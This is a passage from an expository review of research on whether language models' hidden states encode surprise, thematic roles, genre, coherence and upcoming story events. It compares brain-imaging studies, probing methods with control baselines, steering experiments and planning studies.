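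The brain data came from 22 other people who had listened to "Paranoia" in a scanner. Zhang and colleagues used a pattern of brain activity that Zhang and Rosenberg had developed earlier to predict surprise. According to PsyPost's *Researchers identify a shared brain pattern behind feeling surprised*, they built it from scans of 32 young adults doing a task unrelated to stories. The pattern correlated with the model's surprise at 10 words (0.325) and 20 words (0.321), but not significantly at 1 word (0.165) or 30 words (0.279).

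UChicago News' *Mapping surprise in the human mind, with help from AI* describes the match as appearing over chunks of about 10 to 20 words. That fits the brain data, but the match with felt surprise also appeared at 30 words, and the gap between 0.321 and 0.279 is too small to support a precise upper limit. The evidence is stronger that single words are an unreliable guide to surprise at events.

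Comparing hidden states also picks up changes of subject, and surprising events often introduce new people and places. A better test would break the expected plot using familiar words. If Mara finds her goat in the reeds and leaves it there, most readers would be surprised, but the vocabulary hardly changes.

A model can get better at predicting words without becoming more like a human reader. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) compared three families of models, including GPT-2, with brain scans and found that surprisal from the larger models predicted the brain responses less well. Oh and colleagues had earlier traced a similar decline to rare words, which larger models predict better. People have read far less text, so they may still find those words surprising.

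### Who did what to whom

To follow any plot, a reader has to know who does what to whom. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki tested this in *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026) with sentences that use nearly the same words to describe very different events, such as "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and a version in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

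Thirty people read each of 108 such sentences four times in a brain scanner. Fodor and colleagues compared the results with models using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of sentences, they measured how similar the two brain responses were and how similar a model's two representations were, then correlated the two sets of similarities. This avoids matching individual parts of a network with parts of a brain.

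The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. In most pairs, the two sentences differ in vocabulary, so even a crude model can tell them apart. The 918 pairs that share most of their words are more revealing. The researchers also collected human similarity ratings for these pairs as part of an online survey of 502 participants.

| Representation | Correlation with brain responses | Correlation with people's ratings |
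|---|---|---|
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Average result for five transformers | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| Ratings that GPT-4 gave when asked | not tested | 0.838 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. Representations with an explicit place for each role matched brain responses better, although all the correlations were small. People's own ratings, however, barely correlated with the brain responses. Fodor and colleagues suspect this is because comparing pairs of sentences is too different from reading one at a time, but the result still makes it harder to treat the brain data as a direct measure of meaning.

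Infobae's *Un estudio con resonancias cerebrales encontró que los chatbots de IA* (2026) presented this as a finding about chatbots. The study's main comparison used five systems that produce sentence representations, and none was a base model trained only to predict the next token. The researchers separately tested each layer of Llama 3, and most layers also correlated negatively with the brain on the difficult pairs.

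GPT-4's ratings matched people's ratings better than anything else in the study did. GPT-4 also assigned the roles for the representation in the fourth row of the table, so a language model supplied the information that the transformers' representations seemed to lack. Fodor and colleagues accept that transformers can represent roles, but they claim that the models don't combine roles with word meanings the way the brain does.

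Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found a similar split inside four language models. Swapping the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted upon) had little effect on the overall similarity of two sentences' representations. But some attention heads, the components that select which earlier tokens a model uses, tracked the roles reliably.

### The same information, arranged differently

A toy example shows how a model can have information that barely affects similarity. Suppose a representation has one part for a sentence's words and another for its roles. Both parts have length 1, except that a factor β scales the roles. Swapping the roles reverses the sign of that part and leaves the words unchanged. The cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, is then

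(1 − β²) / (1 + β²)

The two sentences have a similarity of 0.92 when β = 0.2 and 0 when β = 1. But the sign is equally clear in both cases, so a later layer could use it to answer "Who brought whom?" perfectly. Two systems could therefore give identical answers even if one arranges sentences mainly by vocabulary and the other gives roles equal weight.

A strong match can mislead too. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Are Surprised by How Closely the Brain Resembles AI* (2026) reports that as people listened to a podcast, their early brain responses matched the early layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2, and their later responses matched deeper layers. This suggests that brains and models build up meaning in a similar order, but it doesn't show what either one computes at each stage.

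ETV Bharat's *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) describes a study of 17 language models on pattern puzzles. When the researchers switched off the attention heads that best matched people's brain activity, the models could still solve the puzzles. Switching off a different group of heads destroyed their performance. The brain-like heads seemed to help more with taking in the pattern than with working out the answer. Similarities between human and model emotion spaces call for caution too, because part of a model can resemble human brain activity without being essential to the task.

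Human brains may not contain plot rules as a separate component either. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* that rule-based systems could not handle how much language depends on context. They propose that patterns of activity across many neurons represent the different structures of language together. If the brain processes stories the same way, a grammar might describe what readers do even though their brains contain no separate set of rules.

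Similarity measures can miss what two stories have in common when their subject matter differs. Mara's search of the reeds and the man's queue at the ministry are both attempts, but their subject matter would dominate almost any overall comparison. A model could represent the shared category even if its overall representations of the two passages looked unrelated. Researchers can avoid this problem by keeping the words fixed and changing their interpretation. Sava Segal et al. (2025) had people listen twice to a story with a major twist halfway through, so they understood the earlier events differently the second time. Their brain activity differed between the two listenings although the recording was the same, and separate sets of regions reflected the overall situation, the episodes and the characters.

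## Reading genre and narrative features from hidden states

Although their results are easy to misread, probes are the most direct way to check whether hidden states contain information about genre or plot. A probe can find a shared category that an overall comparison misses, because it can ignore everything in a hidden state that doesn't help tell the labels apart.

### How a probing study works

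Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's hidden states record which part of a story each word belongs to. She takes a few hundred stories and labels every word as setting, initiating event, goal, attempt or outcome. She runs the model on the stories, without the labels, and saves the hidden state at every word in one layer. She trains a classifier on most of the stories to predict each word's label from its hidden state, and tests it on the rest.

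The classifier is usually linear. For each label *c* it has a list of weights *w_c* and a constant *b_c*, and it turns a hidden state *h* into probabilities:

*p*(*c* | *h*) = exp(*w_c* · *h* + *b_c*) / Σ_k exp(*w_k* · *h* + *b_k*)

Training changes only the probe's weights and constants, not the language model. The probe has to be tested on stories that weren't used to train it. If words from Mara's story were in both the training and test sets, the probe could learn that "reeds" belongs to an attempt and label the other mention of the reeds correctly from the word alone.

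If the probe correctly labels 80% of the words in new stories, the hidden states may contain something like the parts of a story grammar. But the probe may also have learned the task itself from its training labels, or may rely on vocabulary that goes with each label.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Goat" might always be labelled an outcome and "river" a goal. Because the labels are random, the language model can't have learned them, and the probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label.

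If 95% of the words in the test stories also appear in the training stories, a perfect memoriser gets all of those right and guesses a fifth of the others, for a total of 96%. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Here are some invented results for two probes:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 80% | 45% | 35 points |
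| Small neural network | 83% | 79% | 4 points |

The neural network scores three points higher on the real labels, but it can learn almost any labels, so the difference is very weak evidence about the hidden states.

Hewitt and Liang found this pattern when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A neural network probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Cutting it to 10 units barely changed its accuracy on the real labels (97.2%) but lowered its accuracy on the random ones to 80.6%.

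*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random label never changes, so the best probe for the control task simply memorises each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how few bits are needed to encode the labels given the hidden states. This measure penalises complicated probes without a separate search for the right probe size.

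Control tasks are still standard. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. I think this interpretation is too generous for stories, or at least incomplete.

Words with similar meanings have similar hidden states, so a linear probe can learn that words for searching and asking go with attempts, even if it can't memorise a random label for every word. Such a probe would be highly selective even though it had learned only about vocabulary.

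### Word counts, positions and untrained networks

Other baselines help to rule this out. A researcher can train the same kind of classifier on simple counts of the words in each sentence, on the sentence's position in the story, or on the hidden states of an untrained network, which has the same design as the model but random weights. Suppose the 80% from before looks like this beside them (the numbers are again invented):

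| What the linear classifier receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's hidden states | 80% |
| Word counts | 74% |
| Hidden states of an untrained network | 70% |
| Position in the story | 60% |

Most of the 80% is then available from the words alone, and only the last six points need another explanation.

The untrained network does well because its hidden states still differ from word to word. Hewitt and Liang tested a version of ELMo in which the layers that combine words with their context were untrained. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, against 96.6% for ELMo's trained second layer. The two differed more in selectivity, which was 20.6 points for the untrained version and 31.4 for the trained layer, so the probe relied less on each word's identity when applied to the trained layer.

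Settings tend to come first in stories and outcomes last, so a probe could tell them apart by position alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, has a control that would suit stories well. It shuffles the labels among hidden states from the same position, so position predicts the shuffled labels as well as the real ones. All 50 of the study's main probes did better on the real labels.

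A vocabulary effect does little to weaken evidence for a genre signal, since vocabulary is part of what makes a comedy different from a tragedy, but it would undermine a result about plot order.

### Time, space, cause and character

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) labelled 5,088 words or short phrases from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others". ChatGPT proposed the labels and the researchers checked them all. A linear probe on the last layer of BERT, an older language model, was right 94% of the time on held-out words. A probe given random numbers instead of hidden states scored 47%.

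The control is very weak, which makes that gap less impressive than it looks. Random numbers contain no information about the word, so any representation that identifies the word would beat them. "Others" makes up 70.1% of the labels, so a program that always answered "others" would score 70%, far above the control.

A slightly better program could label every pronoun and proper noun as a character and everything else as "others". Pronouns and proper nouns account for about 79% of the character labels, so this rule could score at most 88%, and mislabeling words like "it" and "Netherfield" as characters would lower that. Bei and colleagues acknowledge that their labels overlap with parts of speech and leave a comparison with a part-of-speech baseline for later work.

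Causality is the category closest to plot, and it has only 25 examples, 11 of which are the word "for". The probe found six of the eight examples in the test set and wrongly flagged six other words. The sample is tiny and the labels for "for" are inconsistent, so this is weak evidence that the probe can separate causal uses of "for" from other uses, which would be impressive.

BERT was also trained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, so its hidden states can reflect later words, and the results bear only indirectly on next-token prediction. Even a perfect score would show that BERT recognises words that signal a cause, but not that it represents why Mara crossed the river.

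### Emotions and genres, sentence by sentence

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used a model's own ratings of stories as labels. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta, short synthetic stories. After each sentence, they asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust. They also asked about six genres and six arbitrary concepts, such as animals and magic. Each rating was an average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gave each one and rescaled to between 0 and 1.

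In a separate run, the model received each story without a question. Bigelow and colleagues saved the hidden state at the end of each sentence, trained linear probes on 2,500 stories to predict the ratings, and tested the probes on 500 new stories. At layer 9, the typical error was 0.09 for emotions and genres and 0.11 for the arbitrary concepts.

In one story, a boy called Samuel falls into a hole, finds a group of trapped creatures and frees them. The happiness rating drops when he falls, then recovers after the rescue, and the probe's predictions follow the same pattern. So the hidden states contain much of the information needed for the rating before anyone asks for a rating.

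This is reasonable evidence that the hidden states contain a genre signal and an estimate of mood that changes as the story proceeds. But the study does not compare its probes with word counts or an untrained network, and words such as "cheered" and "scared" are strong clues by themselves. The training stories also come in fixed styles, such as tragic and lighthearted, which probably makes their vocabulary more predictable than that of human fiction.

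Bigelow and colleagues then tested whether the model's ratings and hidden states arrange related concepts in the same way. For each concept, they collected the points in stories where it was strongest. They reduced the ratings and the hidden states to separate two-dimensional maps and found each concept's centre on both. If the two arrangements match, and sadness is close to fear and far from happiness on one map, it should be on the other too. The distances between centres on the two maps had a correlation of .92 for emotions and .89 for genres.

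The arbitrary concepts served as a control, since they shouldn't form an orderly space. Their correlation was lower but still .71. Bigelow and colleagues attribute this to concepts that tend to occur together in the stories. Stories with animals often contain magic, for instance, because many of the animals talk. This could also explain part of the result for genres. If the tragic stories are usually also melancholy, both maps will place those two genres close together, whatever the model has learned about genre.

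Six concepts also give only 15 pairs. Even if those pairs were independent, which they aren't, a correlation of .71 from 15 pairs would have a 95% confidence interval from about .31 to .90. That interval includes the .89 correlation for genres, so the contrast with the control is suggestive at best.

### Changing the ratings

The steering results are stronger because they show that the directions affect what the model does. Bigelow and colleagues added a concept's direction to the hidden states while the model read, then asked for ratings again. When they used the probe's weights as the direction, a change at one layer disappeared a few layers later, and they had to steer across seven layers to affect the ratings. Steering at a single layer worked when they instead used the difference between the average hidden states of two contrasting sets of examples.

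Steering toward one concept also changed the ratings for others. For example, adding sadness raised ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Distances on the map of ratings partly predicted these changes for emotions (a correlation of .65) and genres (.42), but not for the arbitrary concepts.

These experiments measured the model's answer to a question about the story. If steering toward tragedy made the model continue Mara's story with a drowned goat, that would be much better evidence that it uses genre to predict text. The model had also gone through post-training, so the results don't isolate what it learned from next-token prediction.

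*Meandering on Manifolds*, a summary by Goodfire, the AI company behind the study, argues that prediction rewards this kind of tracking because a story's arc can depend on one word. Its example is the moment in *Star Wars* when Darth Vader tells Luke who he is. This is a poor example because the line is so famous that a model could complete it from memory. The choice between "married" and "buried" illustrates the same point without that problem.

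### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2026), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, controlled the wording much more tightly. They used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from a psychology experiment on reading. In one version of a story, Mary has been a strict vegetarian for ten years. In the other, she never worries about her diet. Both versions later contain the same sentence, in which she orders a cheeseburger and fries.

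The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of that sentence. The sentence is identical in both versions, so any difference in the hidden state must come from the earlier text. They kept both versions of each story in the same set, either training or test. They also probed the end of the story and asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7.

| Model | Probe at the key sentence | Probe at the end of the story | Model's coherence ratings |
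|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 74% |

The figures show how accurately each method separated coherent from incoherent stories, where guessing would give 50%. Some models barely distinguished the two in their average ratings; Qwen2.5 7B, for example, gave coherent stories 6.63 and incoherent ones 6.61. Llama 3.1 70B distinguished them best, with averages of 6.47 and 4.61. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before they answer, and they sometimes flagged harmless details, such as a man doing extra workouts before and after his walks.

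The probes had an advantage in this comparison, though, because they were trained on labelled examples and the researchers chose where to apply them. The models had to rate a whole story with one sentence out of place, and 6 out of 7 is not an absurd rating for such a story.

The drop at the end of the story has at least two possible explanations. The information may fade as the model reads on, or it may stay in the hidden states at the cheeseburger sentence, where later tokens can still retrieve it but a probe at the last token would miss it. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026), an ablation study, notes that such probing also does not show which components contribute to a model's narrative behaviour.

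To detect that the cheeseburger doesn't fit the story, a model has to carry forward some information about Mary, which is a modest form of state tracking. De Langis and colleagues suspected that the probes were detecting unexpected events rather than incoherent ones, so they added a third version of each story. In this "qualified" version, a friend overhears that somebody is a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes it is Mary. The cheeseburger now makes sense, although the text still mentions a strict vegetarian.

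New probes distinguished incoherent stories from coherent ones with 80% to 92% accuracy, but from qualified ones with only 41% to 64%. De Langis and colleagues conclude that the models lack a robust representation of coherence, and suggest that learned expectations explain the probes' success.

The first conclusion seems right, but the second doesn't quite fit the rest of the data. If the hidden states mainly recorded a clash between vegetarians and cheeseburgers, the qualified stories should resemble the incoherent ones and be easy to separate from the coherent ones. But probes separated the qualified stories from the coherent ones with only 43% to 54% accuracy. The qualified stories were hard to tell from either of the other kinds, so the test doesn't show what the original probes had picked up. 25 stories of each kind may have been too few to detect a subtler difference.

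### World knowledge or knowledge of the story

In some pairs, like Mary's, the conflict concerns a character's traits, which are known only from the story. In others, it concerns the setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert, and general knowledge helps. The probes did better on the setting conflicts, and de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely more on world knowledge than on the story.

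They also cite perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. In an earlier version of the study, de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) report average perplexities for the 18 original pairs. For Llama 3.1 70B, a setting conflict raised the perplexity of the key sentence from 16.0 to 31.3, and a trait conflict raised it from 6.3 to 11.7.

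The setting conflict increases perplexity three times as much as the trait conflict in absolute terms, but both roughly double it. Prediction loss rises by about 0.97 bits per token for the setting conflict and 0.90 for the trait conflict. Setting conflicts caused the larger proportional rise in four of the six models and trait conflicts in the other two, so the perplexities provide little support for a difference between the two kinds of conflict.

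The comparison with people is also weak, because it depends on how much a conflict slowed readers down, and the researchers did not have enough data to test whether that differed between setting and trait stories. Readers took about as long over the key sentence in both kinds, 1,968 milliseconds for settings and 1,914 for traits, but these times don't measure the slowdown.

### Plot or plausibility

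Models clearly do represent whether an event is plausible. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, a study led from Brown University, compared sentences like these:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Probable | chilling a drink using ice |
| Improbable | chilling a drink using snow |
| Impossible | chilling a drink using fire |
| Inconceivable | chilling a drink using yesterday |

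For each pair of categories, they took matched sentences, subtracted one sentence's hidden state at the final full stop from the other's, and averaged the differences to get a direction in the model's hidden states. To classify a new pair of sentences, they checked whose hidden state lay further along that direction.

They built the directions from one set of sentences and tested them on three other sets, which broke different rules. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or outperformed the sentences' probabilities, and they also outperformed random directions and the main directions of variation in ordinary text.

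One test set contained pairs such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which use the same words, so word counts can't separate them. In another, the implausible sentence contained the more closely associated words. For example, a microscope has more to do with scientific research than a traveller does, but only the traveller could fund it. Sentence probabilities were systematically wrong on these pairs, while the directions classified them reliably.

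Lepori and colleagues also compared the directions with people's judgments. They fitted a simple classifier to each measure from Google's Gemma-2-9B and used it to estimate how many people would call an event possible.

| Someone is about to stay awake for | People who said "possible" | Estimate from the directions | Estimate from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
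| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The study is more relevant to next-token prediction than the others because it followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model, through training. The distinction between inconceivable events and the rest appeared first, then those between probable and impossible events, probable and improbable events, and finally improbable and impossible events.

Plausibility also involves more than likelihood. In *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), the source of many of the sentences, people gave impossible and inconceivable events almost the same near-zero likelihood but could still tell them apart.

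In a preliminary steering experiment, Lepori and colleagues added the directions while two small models completed sentences. Gemma-2-2B normally continued "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon". Steering it toward the impossible gave answers such as "video game" and "snake". As expected, the continuations became more surprising as the steering moved from improbable to inconceivable. However, the experiment compared steering only with no steering, and almost any large disturbance might make a model's text more surprising.

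The incoherence probes can't have relied on this kind of plausibility alone, because ordering a cheeseburger is ordinary. It is strange here only because the story has said that Mary is a vegetarian. But plausibility in context would be enough to explain the result, without any categories of plot. Mary's order would have the same place in a story grammar whether or not she was a vegetarian.

An event's plausibility doesn't determine whether it fits the plot. If Mara's goat sprouts wings and flies home, the event is impossible, but it is still the right kind of outcome because it settles whether she gets her goat back. If she searches the reeds and the next sentence describes her neighbour painting a fence, both events are plausible, but the search has no outcome. A probe for plot order should accept the flying goat as an outcome and reject the fence painting, while a probe for plausibility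 should do the reverse.

### Probes for the parts of a story

A limited search of preprints found no study that trains probes to find Propp's functions, or the categories of a story grammar, in a model's hidden states. Researchers have used Propp's functions mainly to label or generate text. Liu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Gervás tested whether language models can label folktale synopses with these functions, and they note that such discrete functions are well suited to classification. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), which examines Chinese stories written by models, draws on Propp's list of 31 functions.

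Labels are therefore available, but an ordinary probe for them would be hard to interpret. An interdiction usually comes near the start of a tale and contains words such as "never" and "must not", so a probe could identify it from its position or vocabulary alone.

The method of de Langis and colleagues suggests getting around this by keeping a sentence fixed and changing its role. "She crossed the river" is an attempt if Mara is looking for her goat on the far bank, an outcome if she has spent the day trying to get across, and part of the setting if she does it every morning before the story begins. Counting the words in the sentence would not distinguish these roles.

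## Whether models carry information about events they have not yet written

A story grammar is partly a set of expectations about what comes next. Under such a grammar, an outcome should follow once Mara has crossed the river to search the reeds. A model that relies on the grammar should encode that an outcome comes next before it writes one. A probe could test for this by using the model's activations at the end of one event to predict what kind of event follows.

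The model wouldn't need a separate representation of the future, because its representation of the current event can carry information about later ones. Suppose 70% of attempts lead to an outcome and 30% to another attempt, and every outcome leads to a new initiating event. If a hidden state records that the current event is an attempt, that is enough to predict a 70% chance that the next event is an outcome and a 70% chance that the one after that is an initiating event.

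Language models do hold this kind of information about sources much simpler than stories. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) prompted six open models with sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the probabilities of the source's hidden states, with peak R² values (the share of variation explained) between 0.83 and 0.99. The models predicted about as well as before when edits were confined to the part of their activations that the probes had identified, but much worse after control edits.

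Almost anything that persists through a story also helps predict what happens later. A probe that predicts the next event may therefore be relying on a rule about plots or just on a persistent feature of the story, such as frequent arguments.

### Preparing for later words or leaving a trail

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two reasons why hidden states might predict later text. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something at the current token that doesn't help predict the next token but will help predict later ones. With *breadcrumbs*, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones.

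The information that Mara is looking for her goat would be a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict "searched" right after "She crossed the river and" and is still useful when the goat turns up. It would be pre-caching if the model computed where the goat was hiding while it was still writing about the miller's cheese.

Training can reward pre-caching even though it scores each prediction separately. The model predicts later tokens partly from the hidden states at earlier ones, so training also adjusts the earlier computations to reduce the loss at later tokens. Wu and colleagues blocked this adjustment, so that the computation at each position was trained only to predict the next token. They call this myopic training and measure pre-caching by how much it increases the loss.

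The researchers first built an artificial task that strongly favours calculating information before it is needed. Each position receives a random number *x*. The right answer is usually *x* itself, but sometimes it is the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for a small network, but calculating one at each position, in case it is needed later, is easy. An ordinary two-layer transformer learned to do this. Even when the sum was the answer only 1% of the time, its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic version and 1.26 for always answering zero.

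On real text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could use only the current token reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of the lookahead in small models. They also found that pre-caching became more important as models grew, up to the largest they tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters.

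These experiments provide little evidence about plots, because the training passages were only 64 tokens long. The five-sentence version of Mara's story would just about fit, but the version with the boat would not.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also offers evidence for breadcrumbs over pre-caching. In Google's Gemma 2, the features that owed most to pre-caching contributed less than other features to predicting tokens up to five places further ahead.

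### Articles, rhymes and animals

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. A model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a suitable lead-up to it (backward planning).

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest test is whether a model correctly chooses "a" or "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", the right article depends on a word the model has not written yet, "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. They then decomposed the models' internal activity into features, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and found features for the planned word. Switching these features off made the models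 worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them fivefold corrected many of the smaller models' mistakes.

*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) used a probe to predict the word after a grammatical article from the model's hidden state just before the article. At best, about 90% of the probe's top-five guesses agreed with the model's own later predictions.

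The base versions of Qwen-3 chose "an" slightly more often than the assistant versions did, so next-token prediction alone can teach this skill. But for "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the right continuation is "is 1", only the assistant versions became reliable at choosing "is", although the base versions could do the subtraction.

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe an earlier study in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". A "rabbit" feature was active before the model began the line, and changing that feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

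Qwen-3, by contrast, usually starts the second line of a rhyming couplet without representing a particular final word, and retrieves the required rhyme near the end of the line. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new second line led up to that rhyme no better than the original second line did.

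Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also found that a model may not use information that a probe can detect in it. In the largest models of three families, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This produced the other couplet's rhyme in up to 63% of Gemma-3-27B's completions, but had almost no effect on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, which kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

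Ma and Rui also tested ordinary text, where at eight tokens ahead their probes no longer did better than guessing from word frequencies. They trained these probes on completions of only 1,000 passages, which may be too few for a task with so many possible answers. How far ahead a model's computation reaches also seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the computation related mainly to the next few tokens on text from a context-free grammar, but extended much further on path-finding problems.

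The test closest to storytelling is predicting which animal a model will write about. In 2025, Dong and colleagues had models write stories and found that a probe could predict a character's species from the prompt alone. Hanna and Ameisen repeated this with the first sentences of 1,000 children's stories, asking each model to add a sentence that introduces a new animal. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 in almost every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced the hidden states at the last token of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The animal from the other prompt appeared less than 10% of the time, and usually the original animal didn't change.

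So the probe had found something that predicts the animal but mostly doesn't determine it. The probe may have detected the setting, for instance, since a story about a pond is more likely to introduce a duck than a camel. The models could still get the setting from the rest of the prompt after the replacement.

### Labelling 23,355 events

These tests all concern particular words. A rule of plot order would predict only the kind of event, which might be possible much further ahead in the text.

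*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models carry information about events they have not yet written. It used four open models of 24 to 32 billion parameters: OLMo 3.1, Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2. Each model wrote 500 stories from the prompt "Write a long story", for a total of 2,000. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol then divided the stories into 23,355 main events, or nearly 12 per story.

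The annotator's instructions define a main event as a development that gives the story a meaningfully new state. They leave out small actions and intermediate steps, and combine closely connected changes into one event. After choosing the events, the annotator labelled each one by where the change happens:

- internal, for a change within a character, such as a decision or discovery (54.5% of events)
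- social, for a change in relationships, status or membership of a group (25.8%)
- world-state, for a change in the physical situation, such as who has what or where somebody is (58.1%)

About a third of the events had more than one label. Three people checked the events from 30 of OLMo's stories. By majority vote, they accepted 91.9% of the annotator's events as main events, compared with 28.6% of comparison passages that contained a minor action. Their majority labels agreed well with the annotator's for world-state and social changes (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.85 and 0.76) and less well for internal changes (0.63). Nobody checked the events from the other three models.

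The labels don't depend on a story's subject, which is one of the things a story grammar requires of its categories. But they classify events in a different way, as some probable labels for Mara's story and the man with the expiring visa show:

| Event | Part of the story grammar | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| The goat doesn't come home | Initiating event | World-state |
| Mara decides to find it before dark | Goal | Internal |
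| The miller trades his oars for the cheese | Outcome of the inner episode | World-state |
| Mara finds the goat and carries it home | Outcome | World-state |
| The ministry lets the man stay until spring | Outcome | Social |

The first and fourth events have the same label but different roles in Mara's plot, while the last two have different labels but the same role. The annotator treats a search as an intermediate step toward finding something, so Mara's search would probably not appear. The annotator could record an unsuccessful attempt as an event if it was important enough, but such attempts made up at most 2% of any model's events. The data therefore contain almost no events in the category that connects a goal to its outcome.

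### How average precision works

Jung and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden state at the end of each event. For each model, they used 300 stories for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. They trained a separate probe for each label and each number of events ahead. For example, one probe predicted whether the next event would be social, and another predicted whether the event after that would be.

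They scored the probes by average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks the cases. Take five moments in different stories, two of which come just before a social event. The probe gives each moment a score, and sorting them from highest to lowest gives this list:

| Rank | Is the next event social? | Share of social events so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | No | 1 of 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 of 3 |
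| 4 | No | 2 of 4 |
| 5 | No | 2 of 5 |

Average precision is the mean of the last column over the rows marked "Yes", which here is (1 + 0.67)/2 = 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. A predictor that gives every moment the same score gets 0.4, because two in five moments come before a social event. This baseline rises with how common a label is, so a score of 0.6 would be good for a rare kind of event and poor for a common one.

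### How far ahead the probes could see

The next-event scores below are averages over the three labels. The text-only predictors use the same kind of linear classifier as the probes, but they take a numerical summary of the story so far as input instead of the hidden states. Google's gemini-embedding-2 model produces that summary. The "whole story" column gives the score for the better of two ways of making it.

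| Model | Hidden states | Whole story so far | Last three sentences | Length only | Same score for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.701 | 0.611 | 0.622 | 0.541 | 0.472 |
| Qwen | 0.643 | 0.602 | 0.609 | 0.520 | 0.430 |
| Gemma | 0.754 | 0.673 | 0.653 | 0.590 | 0.473 |
| Mistral | 0.656 | 0.575 | 0.590 | 0.513 | 0.466 |

Probes on the hidden states outperform the whole-story predictors by 0.041 (Qwen) to 0.090 (OLMo), a statistically significant difference in all four models. But the whole-story predictors, which are computed from the text, account for 57% to 81% of the probes' gain over the baseline. Length alone, measured in sentences and tokens, accounts for between a quarter and two fifths of that gain.

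The probes also beat the baseline at predicting later events, for at least the next four events in every model and the next nine in Gemma. Their gains mostly shrank with distance. In OLMo, for example, the gain fell from 0.229 for the next event to 0.094 for the fourth.

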